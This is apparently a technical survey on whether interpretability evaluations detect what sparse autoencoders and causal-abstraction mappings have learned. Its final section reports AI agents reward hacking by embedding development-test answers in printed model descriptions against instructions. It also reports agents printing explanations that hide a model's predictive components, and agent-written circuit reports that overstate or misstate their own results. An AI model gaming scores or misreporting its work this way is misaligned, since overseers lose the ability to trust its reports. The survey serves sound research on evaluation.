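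Their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. It uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on sparse probing but not on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, significantly higher probing scores in 21, and significantly higher editing scores in 20. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

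The margins are still small for a comparison between learned and partly random dictionaries, partly because the scores start well above zero. An edit that changes nothing would fail to move Paris to Japan but leave every other fact intact, so it should score about 0.5 on causal editing. The baseline JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder confirms this. It failed completely on Llama-3-8B, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score equal to guessing, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that model, the test could therefore show almost no benefit from training.

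### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random of the three baselines. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. A unit-length direction at that limit has a component of 0.8 along its start and a perpendicular component of 0.6, which can be learned.

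In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can reach 0.6 with a true feature, about 30 times the typical chance value. When several latents fire together, their random parts tend to cancel. If four latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the same feature, their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with it.

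Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has less than a one in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out a latent that closely matches the feature, but not one that partly matches it.

They chose 0.8 because most decoder directions in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had barely moved after 5% of training, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction score from small adjustments to random directions. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of only 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69. Sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so these downstream scores depend little on how far the decoder can move.

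This isn't surprising for two of the scores, automated interpretability and sparse probing. Both depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train the encoder without constraints, so an SAE with a random decoder could still learn good concept detectors. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these scores, and it did worse, with a probing score of 0.64 and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

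Even 0.64 is well above guessing for a single latent that responds to a random pattern. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, because among tens of thousands of random detectors some will align with any given concept by chance.

They also tried the baselines with TopK, the design that had done so well on artificial data. The frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one, and they concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial set-up. This doesn't quite follow, because if the scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, a tie on them can't show that TopK failed to find them.

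*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* narrowed its conclusion over time, and the evidence supports the narrower version better. The original abstract, from February 2026, said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract for the ICML presentation later that year says only that the metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The revised paper describes itself as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

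### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another check removes what the language model has learned, rather than restricting what the SAE can learn as frozen baselines do. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

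Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input and output. A control used the trained model but replaced each word with a fresh random vector, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

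The latents were scored by fuzzing, in which a language model is given a description of a latent and a text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance and the similarity between original and reconstructed activations also did not clearly separate trained from random weights. In the smallest models, random versions had lower interpretability scores than trained ones, so the problem seems to grow with model size.

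Bushnaq and colleagues scored transcoders by the rise in prediction loss. That measure doesn't apply here, because a model with random weights predicts very badly with or without the SAE's reconstructions.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different words activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this as the entropy of a latent's activation across words. A latent that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models.

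| Model | Automated interpretability | Entropy across words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar, in the larger models | Low |
| Trained weights, random word vectors | Close to guessing | High |

Entropy would be a poor score by itself because the control also scored high, even though it had nothing consistent to represent. Entropy is informative only for latents that already have an accurate description.

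### Why random networks look interpretable

A random network can preserve structure in its input. Text is sparse in that any given word or topic is absent most of the time. If an activation is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can recover these features, which then get accurate descriptions such as "fires on the word 'file'".

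In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with non-linear layers make their inputs sparser, even when the inputs are unstructured noise. They leave open whether this effect or the previous one matters more in transformers.

On this view, the random model does represent which word is in its input, and the SAE's latent describes that accurately. A high score still wouldn't be evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

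Several researchers replied that the scoring is at fault. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion from early 2025, one commenter pointed out that latents for single words are the easiest to describe and predict, and that all three sample latents from the random models in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another expected latents from random networks to prove much worse on inspection. The discussion also quotes a check that Anthropic published in 2023, using a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic's researchers found many single-word latents but couldn't make much sense of the others, and concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the text alone does.

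Heap and colleagues largely agree. They don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs did considerably better on trained transformers than on random ones. They object that averaging interpretability scores counts a latent for "file" and one for an abstract idea as equally good.

The same score is also likely to miss absorption. Fifty random passages that don't activate the starts-with-S latent would rarely include the word "short", so a description could score close to 1 despite an arbitrary exception.

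### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should also do better than its earlier checkpoints. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, using SAEs saved at many points during training.

Two of the scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell during training when researchers ablated 500 latents, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than related ones. Spurious correlation removal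 also fell during training for two of four SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents.

The other scores were better but often too noisy for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On several scores, including one version of sparse probing, a different variant came out best in each of the three repeats. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even that did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

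Chanin also repeated the automated interpretability test on one fixed SAE and calculated that two single scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 for the frozen baselines is probably real. The score is repeatable enough, but it depends too little on what an SAE has learned.

### Comparing latents with human labels

Some newer scores compare latents with concepts that people have labelled in advance, instead of asking a language model to describe what the latents do. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed two such scores for SAEs trained on image models. They used photographs of birds, labelled with features such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and photographs of everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them.

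Their matching score uses F1 to measure how closely the images a latent fires on match the images with a given label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled images on which the latent fires). Because SAEs often split a concept among several latents, the method can combine up to three of them and count the concept as present if any one fires. Suppose ten images show a striped belly, one latent fires on five of them and another fires on four others, with no false alarms. The first latent alone has an F1 of 0.67, but the two together have 0.95. The same procedure could repair some cases of absorption by combining the latent for S with the one for "short".

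A match might still come from a coincidence in the data, such as striped birds that usually sit on branches. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single labelled feature, for example a breast that changes from solid to spotted. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their perturbation score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

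where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched latents fire, for the feature that the edit adds and the one it removes. If the latents for "spotted" always switch on and those for "solid" always switch off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the latents don't respond to the edit, it is 0.

They then ran these scores and three existing ones on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations.

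| Score | Does it drop without training? |
|---|---|
| Matching score | Yes, clearly |
| TAPAScore | Yes, to nearly zero |
| MS (whether the images that activate a latent are similar) | Hardly |
| FMS (how well latents predict labelled features) | On everyday scenes, but hardly on birds |
| CKNNA (whether similar images stay close together) | No, the untrained SAE scores higher than trained ones |

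An untrained SAE gets a higher matching score as its dictionary grows, because a larger pool of random latents is more likely to contain one that fits a label. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

Even after this correction, a high matching score can be misleading. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird photographs, the corrected matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained latents that fitted the labels better but responded less to the features themselves. For most designs, medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance.

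An untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen one, which learns a great deal. It is still unknown whether these scores would distinguish a soft-frozen SAE from a fully trained one. The scores also depend on the labels, so a latent that represents something real but unlabelled does not raise them.

Human labels make Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness relevant again. A latent that activates when spots appear has detected spots, which random latents don't reliably do. But the TAPAScore is measured by editing the picture without changing the image model, so it can't establish whether the model uses that latent's direction.

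## Mappings from a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers map each of the algorithm's variables, such as the carried one in addition, to part of the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two give the same answer. With a flexible enough mapping, the answers can always agree even if the network works nothing like the algorithm.

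### Swapping one variable between two inputs

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then checks whether the two results are the same.

| | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
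|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | star, star (match) | circle, square (no match) | No |
| Source input | circle, star (no match) | square, square (match) | No |
| Base input with the source's left result | no match | no match | Yes |

To try this swap in the network, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on the source input and record the activations that supposedly hold the left result. They then run it on the base input, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers run. The network should now answer "yes". The example is fairly demanding because the right answer to both original inputs is "no", so a swap that merely carried over the source's answer would fail.

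If 930 of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 93%. When each pair matches half of the time, even a mapping that points to activations with no effect on the output scores 50%, because the source and the base have the same left result in half of the swaps, and the answer shouldn't change in those.

### Learning a linear mapping

A network may spread a variable over several neurons. Let a be 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the right pair. Suppose one neuron outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. The neurons then output (0, 2) on the base input above and (0, −2) on the source input. Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both a and b, so neither swap changes a alone.

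But the sum of the two neurons is always 2a, and their difference is always 2b. If researchers swap the sum and leave the difference alone, the neurons become (−2, 0), which is what they would output if neither pair matched.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such combinations automatically. It multiplies the activations h by a matrix Q that rotates them onto new axes:

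$$z = Qh$$

Distributed alignment search uses a matrix Q to rotate a network's hidden activations into a vector z, swaps some of z's coordinates between two inputs, and then rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts Q so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides z into one group of coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables and a leftover group for activity that doesn't matter to the task. Researchers originally had to choose the size of each group, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

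The original experiments found a perfect alignment with simple equality relations. Because training selects Q for its score, researchers usually measure IIA on swaps held out of the training data, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does.

### Any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it. The proof allows any invertible mapping within each layer and makes five assumptions.

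| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Usually true of language models, but not guaranteed |
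| The network has a unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer | Likely for large networks and simple algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Easy to check |

The proof turns the activations for each input into a code. Suppose the activations for input 3 become (0.3, 0.3) and those for input 7 become (0.7, 0.7). Either coordinate alone identifies the input. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, since running the algorithm on the input produces those values.

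Suppose the first coordinate stands for the left result. Swapping its value from input 7 into input 3 gives the code (0.7, 0.3). No ordinary input produces this code, so we can translate it back into any activations that aren't already taken. We choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer for this swap. The third assumption guarantees that some exist. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and each code can have its own. Repeating this for every swap and every layer gives an IIA of 100%.

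This mapping is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to produce each answer when it receives suitable activations. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training will find it. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one step. No mapping they trained scored much above 50%. Their non-linear mapping fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but on 1.28 million it reached at most 55%, probably because it was too small to memorize that many.

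### Perfect scores from untrained language models

For other algorithms, training did find nearly perfect mappings. Sutter and colleagues compared linear mappings with non-linear ones built from invertible neural networks. With linear mappings, the IIA on the equality task fell substantially in the network's third layer, which suggests that the separate results for the two pairs are no longer available there. With non-linear mappings, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, and it also exceeded 80% on networks with random weights.

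Sutter and colleagues then tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. One algorithm works out "A and B" and "B and C" separately and then joins them with "or". The other works out "A or C" and then joins the result to B with "and". They trained one network for each algorithm and tried to align each network with both algorithms. The table gives approximate IIAs for the second layer.

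| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear mapping, right algorithm | Linear mapping, wrong algorithm | Non-linear mapping, wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" or "B and C" | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| B and "A or C" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear mappings identified the right algorithm, while the non-linear ones could barely distinguish it from the wrong one, or not at all.

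The most extreme result concerns the IOI task, in which a model has to name the person who receives the object. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear mappings reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. In the largest model, the most complex mapping had an almost perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

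A score supports a hypothesis only if that score would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. With these mappings, researchers can expect an IIA near 100% whether the model is trained or untrained, and in some cases whether the algorithm is right or wrong. A score of 100% therefore gives them no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Sparse autoencoders also got misleadingly good scores on random transformers, but their latents did describe something in the network, the words of its input, whereas here the algorithm can come from the mapping itself.

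Allowing only linear mappings restores much of the test's value, as the experiment with known algorithms shows. But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each variable a network stores occupies its own set of directions in activation space. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear mapping will miss it, and a correct algorithm will look wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of such storage, for example in recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time).

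They call the choice between these two problems the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear mappings because the scores of linear mappings followed the model's progress in training, but they say they can't justify this formally. A linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. They advise using linear mappings when there is reason to think the relevant variables are stored linearly, and otherwise weighing the mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes (classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations) and never settled it.

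### Testing the mapping on new names

One response is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the non-linear mapping failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It still scored 100% on the trained model, where the linear mapping also did fairly well. In this case, the stricter test distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't.

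Testing on new inputs exposes a mapping that has memorised a table, but a mapping that has learned the algorithm will still pass. In the equality task, each object is a list of four random numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet the mapping scored over 80% on untrained networks. It had presumably learned to compare the pairs by itself.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Linear mappings can also produce the predicted answers through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this with a network that copies a number from input to output. The network has three hidden units and outputs 2h₂ + h₃.

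| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₁ + h₂ from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In normal use, h₃ carries the number. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is always 0. Swapping the sum h₁ + h₂ raises it from 1 to 5. The swap keeps the difference between the two units the same, so each rises by 2, and the change in h₂ produces the expected answer. The swap succeeds every time even though it doesn't change h₃.

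Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a single direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They searched separately in an MLP that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task and in the residual stream at the same depth. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything else in the model.

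The table shows the effect of swapping each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A 100% fall in the logit difference means that, on average, the right name's logit is no longer higher than the wrong name's, and a larger fall means that the wrong name's is higher. The middle row shows the result after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, on the main heads that use this information.

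| What they swapped | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: IIA | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| The direction without its inactive part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |
| All activations | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that, like h₁ in the small network, can't influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Testing on sentences with new names and templates did not reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

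### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that such directions are facts about how a network represents information, and that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. In the copying network, removing the inactive part of h₃ leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping the value along this direction from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion under that test.

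That figure depends on the length of the shortened direction. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this direction to a length of 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes, but so does the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the test can therefore separate good directions from bad ones in the copying network. GPT-2's MLP has 768 directions that can affect its output, so the test is more informative there.

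Wu and colleagues also pointed out that an IIA of 4% means DAS failed to find the variable in the MLP, which is the right result. They objected that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but the probabilities in GPT-2 changed much more. A 47% fall in the logit difference reduces the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three such components could reverse the answer.

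In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although swapping the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues replied that each direction had been trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, an uninteresting algorithm that many directions could fit.

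Despite their dispute, both groups found the variable in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and measured an IIA of about 70% there, with hardly any trace of the variable in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues still recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where information can't bypass the swap through a parallel route, and confirming the result with other experiments. For example, they checked that the residual-stream direction closely resembled the one to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive.

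### Several correct algorithms for one network

Both groups also accept that the copying network has no single correct description. The "misleading" direction becomes the one that carries the number under a different choice of axes for the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways at once. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar change of axes in a real model would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that these two parts seem to have different functions.

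Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how often the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. Even an exhaustive search therefore left many explanations with perfect scores.

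Two different algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose a network checks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden unit is 1 if at least one input is on, another is 1 if both are, and the network answers "yes" when the first minus the second is 1. The first algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. The second counts the inputs that are on and checks whether the count is 1. The two hidden units together determine the count, so swapping both swaps the count. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100%.

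These two explanations can coexist because they describe the same computation at different levels of detail. The counting version treats the two units as a single variable, while the other version also predicts what happens when only one unit changes. Multiple explanations are a more serious problem when they predict different results for the same edit to a network, as the two algorithms for "A and B, or B and C" do. At most one can be right about that edit, even if both score perfectly on the swaps researchers tried.

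*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that a network and an algorithm can have many valid mappings between them. Its definition of a representation requires linear maps of limited size between each layer and the output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree after every intervention without showing where the network represents each variable. To make the location explicit, it uses a stricter definition that assigns each variable a separate block of the network. Separate blocks still allow a lookup table if researchers may first apply any invertible mapping, because the proof by Sutter and colleagues also gives each variable its own coordinate.

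## AI agents that optimise interpretability scores

The flexible mappings in the previous section scored 100% because training searched a huge space for whatever raised the score. AI agents now search over whole methods in a similar way. They write code for a new kind of explanation, run it, read the score and try again.

Researchers have always tuned their methods against benchmarks, but an agent can try far more candidates than a person. If one candidate in 500 exploits a loophole in the score, a researcher who tries ten has about a 2% chance of hitting it, while an agent that tries 700 has about a 75% chance. An agent that can read the evaluation code can also look for the loophole directly instead of finding it by chance.

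Trying more candidates also makes random error more misleading. Suppose every candidate has a true score of 0.80 and measurements have a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of ten candidates will typically appear to score about 0.815, and the best of 1,000 about 0.832. Measuring the winner again on new data corrects this error, but it may not reveal a loophole, because a loophole can work on new data too.

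### Models that print their own explanations

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new regression models, which predict a number from a row of data. Each model prints a description of itself as its explanation. The agents tried to improve the models' accuracy on 65 datasets and their interpretability score. To measure interpretability, a language model (GPT-4o) read only the printed description and answered questions about how the regression model behaves. The score was the share of questions it got right.

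For example, a model that has learned from data generated by y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise might print

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

GPT-4o then has to work out what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 5.97. Other questions are about which inputs matter, or which input value would produce a given output.

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 of these tests and randomly split them into 43 that the agents could use during the search and 157 for checking the results afterwards. The table compares two of the new models with two existing ones. The accuracy rank runs from 0 (best) to 1.

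| Model | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (existing) | 0.16 | 17% |
| Linear regression (existing) | 0.60 or worse | 69% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |

The new models also seemed useful in practice. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four data-analysis agents and compared the agents' work with analyses by human experts. The agents' average scores rose by 8% to 73%, with the largest gains for the weakest agents. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models changed their scores by less than 4%, so the gain didn't come just from recommending a package.

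### Recited answers and hidden components

Some of the new models did well on the 43 development tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models by hand and found that many of their printed descriptions contained answers to the development tests, which the agents' instructions had explicitly prohibited. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

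After excluding the suspicious models, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores. Because of this exclusion, the figure overstates how reliable the development score was during the search. They suggest that future agents access the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and answers.

Held-out tests expose recited answers because the new questions have different answers. They are less likely to expose a description that leaves out part of the model. For example, HingeEBM first fits a sum of straight-line segments to the data. If enough error remains, it trains a second, more complex model on that error and adds the two outputs. The printed description covers only the first part, reduced to a single slope for each input, and is headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

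Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. HingeEBM prints a slope of 1.54 everywhere. When x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives −3.2, while the function that generated the data gives −0.6. The hidden part of the model captures the change in slope, so the full model's prediction should be much closer to −0.6, and someone relying on the printed equation would be badly wrong.

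HingeEBM could still pass 71% of the held-out tests, partly because the two scores use different data. For the interpretability tests, the model learns from small artificial datasets, many simple enough that the hidden part contributes little. For the accuracy score, it learns from the 65 benchmark datasets, where the hidden part can help. No test checks whether the description predicts the model's output on the benchmark datasets. Singh and colleagues also graded some answers against the function that generated the data instead of the model's predictions, so an accurate description of the data could pass without describing the model.

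The agents repeatedly designed models that print a simple formula but use a more complex model to make predictions. One prints a linear equation but adds 60% of the output of a hidden random forest of 100 decision trees. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which had the highest interpretability score of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight, prints a short formula but uses a large ensemble to make predictions for batches of data.

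Singh and colleagues call this "display-predict decoupling" and treat it as a design choice, separate from the reward hacking. This is reasonable if the description is meant to summarise the data, and the data-analysis agents did benefit from it. But the description is a degenerate explanation of the model, because the simplicity comes from one component and much of the accuracy may come from another.

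Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.83, although HingeEBM passed only 50% of the tests under GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. Even a better evaluator can't detect a hidden component if the test questions don't depend on it.

### An overnight search for better SAEs

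An agent's score is easier to trust when researchers know the right answer. One of the developers of SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with known features, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on it and left the model running overnight. In each round, Claude proposed a change, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report.

The main score was F1, which here measures how closely the latents' firing matches the presence of true features. By morning, Claude had raised it from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, the score reached 0.97, equal to that of a classifier trained directly on the correct labels.

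Claude's most original change came from a 2010 paper on an older kind of dictionary learning. The SAE makes a first reconstruction, then uses the remaining error to adjust its choice of latents, instead of choosing them in one pass. A single adjustment worked best. More complicated versions explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, so an agent optimising reconstruction would have chosen them.

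The benchmark therefore avoids a major weakness of ordinary SAE scores, but a dictionary with a high F1 can still be partly wrong. The average cosine similarity between the latents' directions and the true ones rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. Much of the remaining gap is because the SAE had only 4,096 latents for about 16,000 features. Even with perfect information about which features were present, a decoder of that size reached only about 0.87.

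Other researchers warned that gains from this kind of search can be noise, because the agent optimises the same evaluation it reports. One of them cited *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes a search for better probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically. A large early fall in error came from "climbing randomness", meaning that the search picked lucky training runs instead of better designs.

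The Gemini researchers also measured how much luck could improve a probe's results. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, chose the best run on validation data and reported its results on separate test data. Choosing the best run instead of a typical one lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, while the best design's loss was 0.039 lower than a simple linear probe's. AlphaEvolve's final probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for a standard attention probe, and beat it in more than 96% of resampled comparisons. At least some of the improvement was therefore real, even though the early progress was misleading.

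The researcher behind the SAE experiment agreed that some of Claude's gains were probably noise, and suspected that Claude had tuned the SAE too closely to one artificial model. It is still unclear whether the changes help on real language models. The adjustment step seemed to break SAEs trained on real activations when it used the setting that worked best on the benchmark. With a weaker setting, the researcher couldn't distinguish any benefit from the noise in SAEBench. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000.

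*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that guards against some of these problems. One program scores candidates during the search, and a second can test the winner afterwards. Before the search begins, one agent reviews the experimental design. Another assesses its scientific fidelity and checks that the two programs are independent and use separate data. The final test should filter out much of the noise, but testing SAEs would still require a score that partly random directions can't match.

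### Circuit reports that contradict their own results

Claude's conclusions in the SAE experiment were sometimes unreliable. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the new idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. This kind of mistake is harder to notice when the main result is a written account of a circuit instead of a single score.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that runs a project's code as well as reading its report. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, of which ten were replications of published research by agents, ten were investigations of open questions by agents, and ten were by human researchers.

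One agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and reported that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis. According to its own output, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Wang and colleagues' original circuit retained 87%. The agent ignored its poor score rather than gaming it, possibly because it remembered the published conclusion, as Bai and colleagues suggest.

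Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions. In its validation tests, ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. In another case, the error made the result look worse. An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

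More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check for consistency between the claims, plan and evidence. Many failures were ordinary, such as missing packages, and human projects had them too, so these figures don't show that agents are less reliable than people.

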